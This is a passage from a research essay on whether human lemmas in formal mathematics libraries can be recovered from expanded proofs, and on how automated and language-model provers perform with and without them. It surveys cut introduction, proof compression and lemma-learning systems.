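Removing lemmas hides them from a learner only if the learner cannot work them out again. Several groups have written programs that look for lemmas in inlined or cut-free proofs, mostly to make long proofs shorter or easier to read.

### Cut introduction

Cut introduction is the reverse of cut elimination. It starts from a cut-free proof and finds lemmas that shorten it. Undoing Gentzen's steps one by one is impractical because some of them discard part of the proof, which would then have to be guessed. Hetzl and colleagues therefore work from the list of instances that the proof uses, the same list as in Herbrand's theorem.

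Here is how their method treats the cut-free proof of P(8) from P(0) and the assumption L₀ that P(n) implies P(n+1) for every n.

1. List the instances. The proof uses L₀ at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.
2. Find a short description of the list. Every number from 0 to 7 is the sum of 0 or 1, 0 or 2, and 0 or 4, so six pieces describe eight instances:

$$\{\alpha,\ \alpha+1\} \quad\text{with } \alpha \in \{\beta,\ \beta+2\} \text{ and } \beta \in \{0,\ 4\}$$

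   Logicians call this description a grammar, because substituting for α and β generates the whole list.

3. Write down a lemma that is sure to work. The grammar says that a proof can use one lemma, about β, at 0 and at 4, and that the lemma's own proof can use L₀ at β, β + 1, β + 2 and β + 3. It does not say what the lemma states. A safe choice is to put everything available into it: P(0), the four implications from P(β) → P(β + 1) to P(β + 3) → P(β + 4), and the negation of the goal, "not P(8)". Between them, the lemma's two uses then supply all eight of the original instances.
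4. Simplify the lemma. First delete the parts that do not mention β. Then merge P(β) → P(β + 1) and P(β + 1) → P(β + 2) into P(β) → P(β + 2), check that the lemma still does its job, and continue. Three merges leave P(β) → P(β + 4).
5. Do the same for α, which gives P(α) → P(α + 2), and assemble a proof that uses both lemmas.

The method has recovered L₁ and L₂, two of the three lemmas in the original proof. The third, L₃, takes P from x to x + 8, and the original proof used it only once, at 0. L₃ saves no instances, so we would not expect a method that looks for savings to find it. Most of the cuts that Aryal counted in mathlib are also used only once.

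Several other grammars describe the same eight instances with six pieces:

| Grammar | Lemma |
|---|---|
| α, α + 1, α + 2, α + 3, with α = 0 or 4 | P(x) → P(x + 4) |
| α, α + 1, with α = 0, 2, 4 or 6 | P(x) → P(x + 2) |
| α, α + 4, with α = 0, 1, 2 or 3 | P(x) → P(x + 1) and P(x + 4) → P(x + 5) |

The last lemma is useless, since it only repeats L₀. When several grammars tie for smallest, the software builds a proof from each and keeps the shortest proof.

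For P(9), which needs nine instances, the software found 693 grammars. Hetzl and colleagues chose one that arranges the instances in three groups of three and gives the lemma P(x) → P(x + 3). A person might well have proved P(9) by doubling up to P(8) and adding one step, but that proof expands to the same nine instances as any other proof of P(9). The lemma therefore comes from the number 9 and cannot reflect how anyone originally proved it.

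Hetzl and colleagues also proved that their method can reverse cut elimination in a limited sense. If each original lemma had a single "for all" or "there exists" in front of a quantifier-free statement, and the elimination discarded nothing, then one of the grammars for the cut-free proof is the grammar of the original proof. It shows how many lemmas the original had and at which terms it used them, though the recovered lemmas' statements may differ from the originals. However, the cut-free proof alone isn't enough to tell which grammar is the original one.

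The method can reduce the number of instances exponentially. For P(2ⁿ), it needs 2n instances instead of 2ⁿ, so 20 instead of 1,024 when n = 10. Hetzl and colleagues proved that the length of the whole proof also drops from exponential in n to proportional to n. This drop in length depends on the simplification in step 4, because the first version of each lemma contains everything the cut-free proof did.

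They then tried the method on cut-free proofs that a program had generated, with these results among others:

| Goal | Lemma found | New length as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Get from (0, 0) to (8, 8) by steps of 1 in either direction | From (x, x) one can get to (x + 2, x + 2) | 53% |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 | Adding 1 to x gives the successor of x | 56% |
| f(4) = 4, where f(0) = 0 and f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1 | If f(x) = x, then f(x + 1) = x + 1 | 45% |

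The third lemma is the induction step a mathematician would use to prove f(x) = x for every x. These proofs never contained human lemmas, although people did choose the problems, which were very regular.

Less regular proofs give weaker results. *Introducing Quantified Cuts in Logic with Equality* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) reports running an extended version of the program on 2,849 proofs by Prover9. The program found a suitable lemma for 19% of them and showed that, for another 49%, no single lemma beginning with "for all" could reduce the number of instances. Nearly half of the proofs had at most ten instances, which leaves little to compress, and those with more than about 50 mostly exceeded the one-minute time limit. Letting a lemma have several variables helped, since 22% of the proofs the program compressed had no suitable lemma with only one variable.

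### Lemmas of the form "for all x there is a y"

The lemmas that shorten proofs most have alternating quantifiers and are much harder to recover. *The problem of Π₂-cut-introduction* (Leitsch and Lettmann, 2016) extended the method to a single lemma of the form "for all x there is a y".

Their main example concerns arrows between objects. From each object x there is an arrow to at least one of f₁(x), …, fₙ(x), but the assumptions do not specify which. The goal follows from any path of n − 1 arrows. A cut-free proof has to cover every possible path, which takes more than nⁿ quantifier inferences, or over ten billion for n = 10. With the lemma "from every x there is an arrow to some y", one can follow a path without knowing where each arrow goes. (The full example also requires y to have a certain form.) The number of quantifier inferences is then only proportional to n.

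Leitsch and Lettmann proved that their method can achieve exponential savings of this kind. However, while every grammar for "for all" lemmas yields a lemma, some grammars of the new type yield none, and it is an open problem whether an algorithm can always tell which ones do. The method also needs someone to supply the grammar. Leitsch and Lettmann left it to later work to find a good grammar from a list of instances and to recover several such lemmas at once.

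A more basic obstacle is that cut introduction needs a cut-free proof as its input, and a statement such as I(2₅) has no cut-free proof short enough to write down. Full cut elimination would therefore hide that statement's lemmas but leave no proof to learn from.

### Finding inlined theorems with a neural network

In the closest test on a human library, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (*REFACTOR*, 2024) used inlining on a version of Metamath's main database with 27,220 theorems. They took proofs that cite other theorems, replaced one citation in each with the cited theorem's proof, and trained a neural network to mark the inserted steps.

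One theorem, for example, is that if A is true, then B implies A. Its proof applies modus ponens to the axiom "A implies that B implies A". When this proof replaces a citation of the theorem in a longer proof, the network has to mark the axiom, the modus ponens step and the small steps that check their formulas, and nothing else.

Zhou and colleagues excluded expanded proofs with more than 1,000 steps and limited how often common theorems appeared, leaving 124,294 examples. The theorems the network had to find in the test were never targets during training. The best network, with 4.5 million parameters, classified 85.6% of the steps correctly. In 19.6% of the test proofs it made no mistakes and so recovered the human theorem exactly. A network with 80,000 parameters did so in only 2.3%. Both networks are tiny by current standards, so a modern system could probably do much better.

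Zhou and colleagues collected the 1,923 most frequent subproofs in the same data and found that only 1.7% were theorems in the library. This percentage is the share of guesses that match any human theorem, so it is not directly comparable with the previous one. But it suggests that frequency alone is a poor guide to which subproofs people name as theorems.

The 19.6% result is little evidence of how well a network would recover lemmas in a fully cleaned library, because only one citation in each test proof was expanded, and only by one level. All the other human theorems remained in place, with their names. Training proofs could even cite a theorem held back for testing by name, as long as it was not the theorem to be recovered there. The inserted steps may also have stood out by citing more basic theorems than the steps around them. When a smaller network than the best one was given only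 the shape of the proof, without names or formulas, its exact recovery fell from 13.3% to zero. Names and formulas were not tested separately, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network would do with formulas but no human names.

The network also marked valid theorems that were missing from the library. It found 1,907 of these in the expanded proofs, and 16 more when Zhou and colleagues ran it on 22,017 of the library's original proofs. After they rewrote the library to use the new theorems, the 16 averaged 733.5 uses each. One theorem accounts for 8,594 of the 11,736 uses, and without it the average is about 209. The low yield from the original proofs may mean that people had already named most of the useful pieces, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, or that the network had learned to spot signs of insertion.

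The new theorems helped an automated prover called Holophrasm. It proved 557 of 2,720 test theorems when trained on the original library and 632 when trained on the rewritten one. About 31% of its successful proofs used at least one new theorem. This gain came from the whole collection of new theorems, including those from the expanded proofs, so it cannot be attributed to the 16. The prover also had a complete human library in both cases, so the results do not show how it would do without one.

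### Compressing fully expanded proofs

Wernhard and Zombori (2025), in *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, expanded proofs down to the axioms. They could do this only for small cases, because the median theorem in the first 60% of Metamath's database has an expanded proof of size 3 × 10⁵⁴. They used 17 of the 44 theorems highlighted on Metamath's website, the ones their software could expand and compress in under a minute. Most are basic results in logic and set theory, such as the law of excluded middle and Russell's paradox. The 17 expanded proofs have a total size of about 5 × 10²².

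The compression program finds the most common pair of adjacent steps, gives the pair a name, replaces every occurrence with the name, and repeats. A named piece can have blanks, so in f(g(h(a)), g(h(b))) the program could name the pattern g(h(_)) and use it once with a and once with b. A DAG could not merge g(h(a)) and g(h(b)). The program then removes names that save no space and merges duplicates. For each remaining name, it calculates the most general statement that the named piece of proof proves, and this statement is the recovered lemma.

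| Version of the 17 proofs | Size | Named pieces | Pieces whose statement is in Metamath | Pieces whose statement is in the human proofs of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 21,472 | 927 | 21% | 18% |
| Machine compression | 3,017 | 534 | 34% | 29% |
| Human version | 2,302 | 690 | | |
| Human version, compressed further | 1,831 | 339 | | |

The 29% amounts to about 150 lemmas, out of 673 in the human version. Even the DAG recovers a similar number, though mixed with more pieces that nobody named. A program with no knowledge of mathematics could therefore recover a good part of a library's lemmas after the library had been expanded to the axioms and stored in this way.

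The table also gives a rough estimate of how much space the human lemmas save. The machine's version is 31% larger than the human one, although about 70% of its lemmas do not appear in the human version. For storing these proofs, a largely different set of lemmas is nearly as good. But the human lemmas still contain information that the program failed to find, since it compresses the human version to 1,831 and the expanded proofs only to 3,017. A better compression program might close some of this gap.

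Wernhard and Zombori also compressed the human proofs in most of the first 60% of the database, one topic at a time and without expanding them first. This reduced their total size by 7%, with reductions ranging from 4% for basic algebraic structures to 30% for one branch of set theory. The compression required more than 10,000 new names, so by this measure people had missed few large savings.

Any program that only compresses proofs would miss many human theorems. Of the theorems that other proofs cite, 12% make the database larger and another 10% leave its size unchanged. People also state about 8% of theorems less generally than their proofs allow, and a program that calculates the most general statement will not reproduce these versions. The results also depend on what the program compresses. An earlier method by Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban compressed the formulas in proofs rather than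 the proofs' structure, and its definitions were rarely interesting to mathematicians.

### Inventing more general lemmas

A repeated piece of proof is often too specific to make a good lemma. Proof-Refactor, Fu and colleagues' system for extracting lemmas from AI-written Lean proofs, tries to correct this in four stages. It extracts promising fragments, designs more general lemmas based on them, proves those lemmas, and rewrites the original proof to use them.

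One of Proof-Refactor's test problems, from the 1968 Putnam competition, involves a sequence of rational numbers whose nth term is within 1/(n + 1) of 0. The original proof took dozens of lines to show that these numbers, together with 0, form a compact set. A standard refactoring tool moved this argument into a separate lemma, which was just as specific and almost as long. Proof-Refactor instead proved that if the nth term of any sequence is within 1/(n + 1) of a point x, then the sequence converges to x. Mathlib already contains the rest of the argument, and the proof shrank from 86 lines to 52.

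The AI judge gave Proof-Refactor an average of 4.27 on the 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition, against 3.96 for the standard tool. On 96 more proofs from PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, the averages were 4.19 and 3.75. Proof-Refactor used a second language model to choose fragments and suggest lemmas, and without that model its results were on average worse than the original proofs.

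Nobody had removed human lemmas from the proofs beforehand, so this experiment does not test recovery. Both language models were trained on large amounts of human mathematics, and the judge rewarded lemmas that fit the style of mathlib. The experiment does show that a system with this background can produce general lemmas of a kind that compression would miss.

### Traces of human choice or natural structure

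When a program finds a human lemma in an expanded proof, the lemma may be a trace that people left behind, or it may be a part of the problem's structure that any efficient learner would find.

The Metamath experiments mostly measure traces of the lemmas people chose. An expanded proof contains a hundred copies of some argument because a person cited the same lemma a hundred times, directly or through other lemmas. If that person had proved the theorem differently, different pieces would repeat, and the program would extract those as lemmas instead. Expansion also leaves the intermediate statements in place. REFACTOR's network learned directly from lemmas that people had chosen to name, so its successes are even harder to attribute to the mathematics alone.

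Cut introduction provides better evidence for natural structure, because it found the induction step for f(x) = x in a proof that never had a human lemma. But its successes were on tiny problems with an obvious pattern, and on the more varied Prover9 proofs it usually found nothing.

In Wernhard and Zombori's results, about 5% of the machine's lemmas, or roughly 25, are in Metamath's database but are not cited in the human proofs of the 17 theorems, so they cannot be left over from citations there. Someone still found them worth naming elsewhere. This suggests that people and compression programs sometimes arrive at the same lemmas independently, although the program was still working with combinations of steps that people had written.

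Recovery is a problem for a plan to clean a library under either explanation. If the lemmas are traces of human choices, the cleaning has failed to remove them. If they are natural structure, a capable learner will find them anyway, and removing them only adds to its work. The explanations predict different results for a machine that never sees a human proof, but none of these experiments tests those predictions. A direct test would have a prover work from the axioms without a library, compress the proofs it finds, and count how many of the resulting lemmas are in Metamath or mathlib. Comparing that count with the count for expanded human proofs of the same theorems would show how much of the overlap depends on people having written the proofs.

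## Experiments: how provers perform with and without human lemmas

Researchers can measure how much lemmas help a prover by having it try to prove the same theorems with different sets of lemmas. They first did this with classical automated provers, which search by fixed rules, and later with language models.

### Adding unnamed lemmas from human proofs

Only a tiny fraction of the statements proved in a formal library are named as theorems. *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (Kaliszyk and Urban, 2014) tested whether automated provers would do better if they could also use some of the unnamed statements. The experiments mainly used Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, in the proof assistant HOL Light. Flyspeck had 23,323 named theorems, but checking it took 1.7 billion primitive inferences, each of which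 proves a statement. About a million candidate lemmas remained after Kaliszyk and Urban merged duplicates and kept only the results of tactics.

They had reasons to doubt that people had named the best ones. Earlier studies of formal libraries had found duplicate theorems, as well as strong unnamed lemmas that authors proved over and over. One of their scores for a candidate lemma was

$$Q = \frac{U \times D}{S}$$

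Here S counts the symbols in the lemma's statement. D counts the axioms and named theorems at the bottom of its proof when written out as a tree, so a lemma with a high D would take a lot of work to prove again. U counts the routes by which named theorems depend on the lemma. A lemma with S = 20, D = 40 and U = 10 scores 10 × 40 / 20 = 20. Because D is the size of a tree, it can grow as fast as in the doubling example, and on Flyspeck it overflowed the integers in an existing program.

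For each of 1,796 Flyspeck theorems, a learning program picked premises based on what the human proofs of similar earlier theorems had used. Automated provers then had 30 seconds to find a proof from those premises. They could not use intermediate statements from the theorem's own human proof.

| Unnamed lemmas added to the named theorems | Theorems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 517 | 28.8% |
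| 1,000 | 501 | 27.9% |
| 5,000 | 502 | 28.0% |
| 10,000 | 601 | 33.5% |
| 20,000 | 638 | 35.5% |
| 60,000 | 661 | 36.8% |
| All, about a million | 378 | 21.0% |

The provers did best with 60,000 extra lemmas and worst with all of them, presumably because the useful ones became too hard to pick out. The rows seem to combine different numbers of search strategies, so they probably used different amounts of compute. The scores also drew on proofs from later in the library. In a stricter test on part of HOL Light's core library, with scores based only on earlier proofs, the share proved rose from 61.7% to 64.8%.

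Some of the lemmas that helped were trivial, such as −1 × −1 = 1. A person would see no need to name this, but a prover that already has it can avoid deriving it from general facts about multiplication. The best lemmas for a machine may therefore differ from the best ones for a person. The experiment does not show that provers can do without human lemmas, though, because the named theorems were available in every row and every added lemma was a step in some human proof.

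Kaliszyk and Urban also measured how much intermediate goals help provers. With their best scoring method, the provers could prove 1,066 of the 1,954 theorems in HOL Light's core library, and 1,200 when they could also use intermediate statements from each theorem's human proof, provided that they could prove those statements themselves from the named theorems. In the extra 134 cases, the provers could do every step and lacked only a suitable intermediate goal. Other intermediate goals might have worked equally well, but none were tested.

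### Lemmas generated from the axioms

Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues (2023), in *Lemmas*, used lemmas that no person had chosen. Their 312 problems concern axioms for propositional logic, and the only rule of inference is modus ponens combined with substitution. A prover called SGCD enumerates possible proofs from the axioms and works out the most general statement that each one proves. A model trained on SGCD's successful proofs then predicts which of these statements would most help with the goal, and other provers receive the best 200 as additional axioms. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, the results were:

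| Prover | Solved without the lemmas | Solved with them |
|---|---|---|
| leanCoP | 77 | 113 |
| Prover9 | 260 | 269 |
| Vampire | 263 | 283 |
| E | 281 | 275 |

leanCoP gained the most, because it works backwards from the goal and cannot reuse the proof of one subgoal for another. The other three provers generate their own lemmas as they search, so they had less to gain. For Vampire, with a limit of 100 seconds, ten lemmas made no real difference, 100 raised the number of solved problems from 227 to 258, and 500 brought no further improvement.

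These gains may come in large part from SGCD. On its own, SGCD solved 285 of the problems in 30 minutes, more than Vampire solved with SGCD's lemmas, and giving SGCD its own lemmas did not raise that number. Vampire with lemmas is in effect two provers run in turn, and the time limit seems to apply only to Vampire. The model that chose the lemmas was also trained on the same set of problems.

SGCD's lemmas also led to a proof that automated provers had failed to find for decades. The logician Carew Meredith showed by hand in the early 1950s that a single complicated axiom implies the law that if a implies b, and b implies c, then a implies c. The only earlier computer proof dates from 2000, when Larry Wos ran a prover several times and carried results and insights from one run to the next. SGCD generated 98,198 candidate lemmas, ranked them by simple rules without learning, and found a proof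 using the first 2,900. The whole process took about four and a half minutes.

SGCD's proof has 46 steps when stored as a DAG, compared with 40 for Meredith's. Written out as a tree, it has 3,276 steps, so a prover that cannot reuse results would face a far longer proof. No person supplied the lemmas, but the search for them drew partly on a human observation. Meredith and Jan Łukasiewicz had noticed that when modus ponens combines two proofs, one often contains the other, and SGCD enumerated proofs of this kind first. Rawson and colleagues call this the key to their success, which also depended on delicate settings.

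### Withholding human lemmas

Researchers who test language models on a formal library usually let the model cite everything that comes before the theorem, including lemmas written only to prove that theorem. In *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) removed those lemmas. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection for the proof assistant Isabelle. With four tries per theorem, the model proved 39.7% of the test theorems with the lemmas and 35.7% without them.

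It therefore lost about a tenth of the theorems it could otherwise prove. This loss is small, but it comes from removing only the last layer of human lemmas. Theorems from other files remained available, and an automated tool called Sledgehammer could search them for useful facts. The model was also weak by current standards. Even with the lemmas, it mostly could not prove theorems whose human proofs had several layers of them, which are probably the theorems where lemmas matter most.

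An experiment on finding lemmas suggests that the rest of the library may help provers much more. In *LeanSearch v2*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept a Lean prover fixed and changed only the tool it used to search mathlib. The prover proved 20% of the test theorems with their search tool, 16% with the next best and 4% with none. Even without a search tool, it could presumably cite any mathlib lemma it remembered from training, so the fivefold difference reflects the benefit of finding the right human lemmas. Removing those lemmas from the library could lower the success rate even further.

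### Provers that propose their own lemmas

A prover without human lemmas might be able to replace them with its own. Dong and colleagues trained a second version of their model to state lemmas in the middle of a proof and prove them separately. During reinforcement learning, this version earned a reward for each new lemma it proved, even if it failed to prove the main theorem. About 38% of the lemmas it proved in training were not in the human data, although some of these were only rewordings of human lemmas.

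| Training, with the author's lemmas withheld at test time | Main test set | Newer theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Human proofs, no lemma proposals | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 37.7% |
| Human proofs, with lemma proposals | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 39.5% |

These figures are for 16 tries per theorem. Training the model to propose lemmas from human examples made it worse at first, and it gained an advantage only after further training with its own lemmas. The advantage almost vanished on theorems from files added to the archive later. A try with lemma proposals may use more compute than a try without them, because it can include separate proofs of several lemmas.

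Unequal compute turned out to explain the results of a better-known system, *LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2024). It had GPT-3.5 build a library of lemmas while working through miniF2F, a set of 488 problems mostly from school competitions. One process wrote proofs and saved the lemmas, while another generalized the saved lemmas and proved ones the first requested. The system was tested on half of the problems, with 100 attempts at each and a human proof in ordinary language to work from. It solved 55.3% of them with its growing library and 50.4% without it.

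LEGO-Prover's library grew to more than 20,000 lemmas, but the prover hardly ever reused them. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found from the system's published logs that only about 6% of the lemmas were shown to the prover when it solved a problem, and exactly one lemma appeared in two solutions. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, then ran the system again with newer models and compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that translates an informal proof directly and keeps no library. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used roughly 6 to 14 times as much compute as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt.

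| Model and share of the miniF2F test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With equal compute, the library did not clearly help any model. The prover copied some of the library's lemmas into proofs, but each was useful for only one problem.

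A smaller and more general library has since done better. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, start with an empty library and alternate between two stages. In the first, a language model tries to prove training problems and breaks the difficult ones into smaller statements. In the second, it groups similar statements, writes a more general lemma for each group, proves the lemma, and discards those that it rarely uses. They removed parts of this process in turn and tested the results on 154 inequalities that were not in the training set:

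| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated refinement | 76 |
| One pass, without grouping similar statements | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| No grouping, with retrieval in the style of LEGO-Prover | 61 |

The full system's library for inequalities had 41 lemmas. The system used 35 of them on the test problems, and 71 of its 104 proofs relied on at least one. The version without grouping had a much larger library and did slightly worse than the version with no library. Flyspeck's provers similarly did worst with a million lemmas. Zhang and colleagues report that their system uses fewer tokens than rival systems on test problems, but building the library beforehand took five rounds over 100 training problems.

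This is good evidence that a prover benefits from a few general lemmas and can assemble them itself. It is weaker evidence that the lemmas need not come from humans, because the machine chose which ones to keep from a stock that people had largely created. Zhang and colleagues say that the lemmas are typically well-known theorems, and most of them were probably in the language model's training data.

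Other recent systems invent lemmas for one problem at a time. In *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a language model first plans the definitions and lemmas that lead to the theorem, and which of them each proof may use. Provers then work on all the lemmas at once. If a lemma is false or too hard, the model revises the plan and keeps whatever has already worked. At least one planned lemma turned out to be false in 292 of the 672 past Putnam problems in PutnamBench.

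One plan needed the fact that a polynomial of degree five with five different integer roots must have at least three nonzero coefficients. The prover failed to show this directly and suggested separate lemmas for the possible cases, such as x⁵, x⁵ + a and x⁵ + ax. It proved all of them in the next round. Each of these lemmas is used only once, so, like linear cuts, they save almost no space in the finished proof. They can still save a great deal of search, since the prover could not find the proof until it had stated them.

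Chung and colleagues compared their system with simpler uses of the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 200 PutnamBench problems. The model solved 6.5% when it had 32 tries at writing a whole proof. It solved 54.5% in 32 tries when it could also check its work in Lean and search mathlib as it went. Their system, which plans lemmas, solved 76.0% and needed several times fewer tokens than the second method to reach a given success rate. Unlike LEGO-Prover's advantage, this one is therefore not just due to more compute. The second method could still state intermediate claims inside a proof, so the comparison measures the value of planning and revising lemmas rather than the value of having lemmas at all.

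Breaking a theorem into lemmas does not always help. Hilbert, an earlier system, splits goals into smaller and smaller subgoals without revising the overall plan. With the same DeepSeek model, it solved 83.6% of the miniF2F test problems in one run, while Goedel-Architect solved 99.2%.

Human-style mathematics also still helped. Goedel-Architect failed to solve nine competition problems in 4 to 12 runs each when it planned from the formal statement alone. It solved all nine when another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave it a proof in ordinary language as a guide. Gemini learned to write such proofs from human mathematics, so the decisive ideas may have come indirectly from humans.

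Provers have improved since 2024, so the older comparisons are limited evidence about current ones. LEGO-Prover's best score on the miniF2F test problems was 50%. By June 2026, Goedel-Architect had solved all 244 of them in Lean, using informal proofs as guides for the last two. It also reached 88.8% on PutnamBench, where some systems with unreleased models had passed 99%. A model that can solve school problems directly may not need the lemma library that helps a weaker model, but the harder problems that current systems attempt may depend more on lemmas.

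### Starting from axioms alone

All of these language models had read human mathematics before the experiments began, so withholding a lemma from the library does not remove it from the model. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, avoided this problem. Their system, Minimo, begins with a language model whose parameters are random and with the axioms of one subject, which is propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It then repeats three steps:

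1. The model writes a conjecture one piece at a time, and a program allows only pieces that can lead to a well-formed statement. Even the untrained model therefore produces meaningful conjectures.
2. The model searches for a proof, rating each step that the formal system allows.
3. The model trains on the results, and aims its next conjectures at statements that are hard for it but still provable.

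Most of Minimo's early searches fail, but they prove other statements along the way. A search for a proof that a + b = b + a might establish only that 0 + 0 = 0. Minimo then treats that statement as if it had been the goal and learns from its proof. This gave it hundreds more true statements to train on.

Minimo became better at proving theorems in all three subjects. It also improved on theorems from a logic textbook and from the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that builds up arithmetic from basic axioms, although it trained on neither. A machine can therefore make some progress in mathematics without human lemmas or proofs. But the textbook and game theorems are introductory exercises, much easier than the olympiad problems in the ZFC test proposed on LessWrong. We also can't tell from Minimo's improvement how much faster it would have learned with human lemmas.

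People still chose Minimo's axioms, which already single out notions such as "group" and "successor". They also designed the formal language, the search procedure and the rule that a good conjecture is difficult but provable. That rule does not measure whether a statement is useful for proving others, which is what makes a good lemma. Minimo learns from its proofs by training on them rather than storing the results as lemmas to cite later.

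Other systems that learn by themselves start with more human material than Minimo. TacticZero and rlCoP learned without human proofs but practised on problems that people had written. STP, a self-play prover that Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, alternates between conjecturing and proving as Minimo does, but it starts from human statements and a model already trained on human mathematics. Its conjectures are variations on existing theorems, so human choices influence which parts of mathematics it explores.

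The Obfuscated Natural Number Game benchmark renames the identifiers in the Natural Number Game but keeps the lemmas and their order. If a prover does worse on this version, it had been relying on familiar names to recall its training data. The human lemmas still help its score, so the benchmark can isolate the effect of names but cannot measure the effect of lemmas.

### The missing comparison

None of these systems trained on a human library that someone had first expanded to primitives, and none of the experiments, including the one with REFACTOR's new theorems, replaced a prover's human lemmas with other lemmas while keeping everything else the same. A direct comparison would give the same untrained model the same axioms and target theorems, with one of four libraries:

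| Library | Contents |
|---|---|
| Human | Lemmas that people named, with the names replaced by numbers |
| Machine-chosen | Lemmas that a program selects from the model's own proofs |
| Random | Provable statements picked at random, equal in number and similar in size to the human lemmas |
| None | Only the axioms |

The random library is necessary because any extra facts could shorten some proofs, and too many make the search harder. If human and machine-chosen lemmas did equally well and random ones did much worse, the model would need good lemmas but not the human ones. If human lemmas did clearly better than machine-chosen ones, people would have chosen more useful lemmas than the program could find within its budget.

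Each version would need the same total compute, including whatever the program uses to find its lemmas. Repeating the comparison with different amounts of compute would show how much more a prover needs with the machine-chosen library to match its performance with the human one. A fifth version could train on expanded or cut-free human proofs, to test the cleaning proposal itself.

The main practical difficulty is finding a suitable model, because a model trained on human mathematics has already learned many of the lemmas, while one trained without it may be too weak to prove anything for which lemmas matter. Minimo's three subjects would be a feasible place to start, but the results might not carry over to the areas of mathlib where theorems depend on hundreds of layers of earlier work.

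An easier first step would be to repeat the Flyspeck experiment with the named theorems replaced by the same number of mined lemmas. Kaliszyk and Urban's selection method can already start from an empty list. In one of their tests on HOL Light's core library, it made little difference whether the method took the human names into account when choosing new lemmas (1,081 theorems proved) or ignored them (1,089), but the provers could still use the named theorems in both cases. Removing those theorems would test whether people had named the right statements, but not whether a prover can do without human proofs, since every mined lemma would still come from one.
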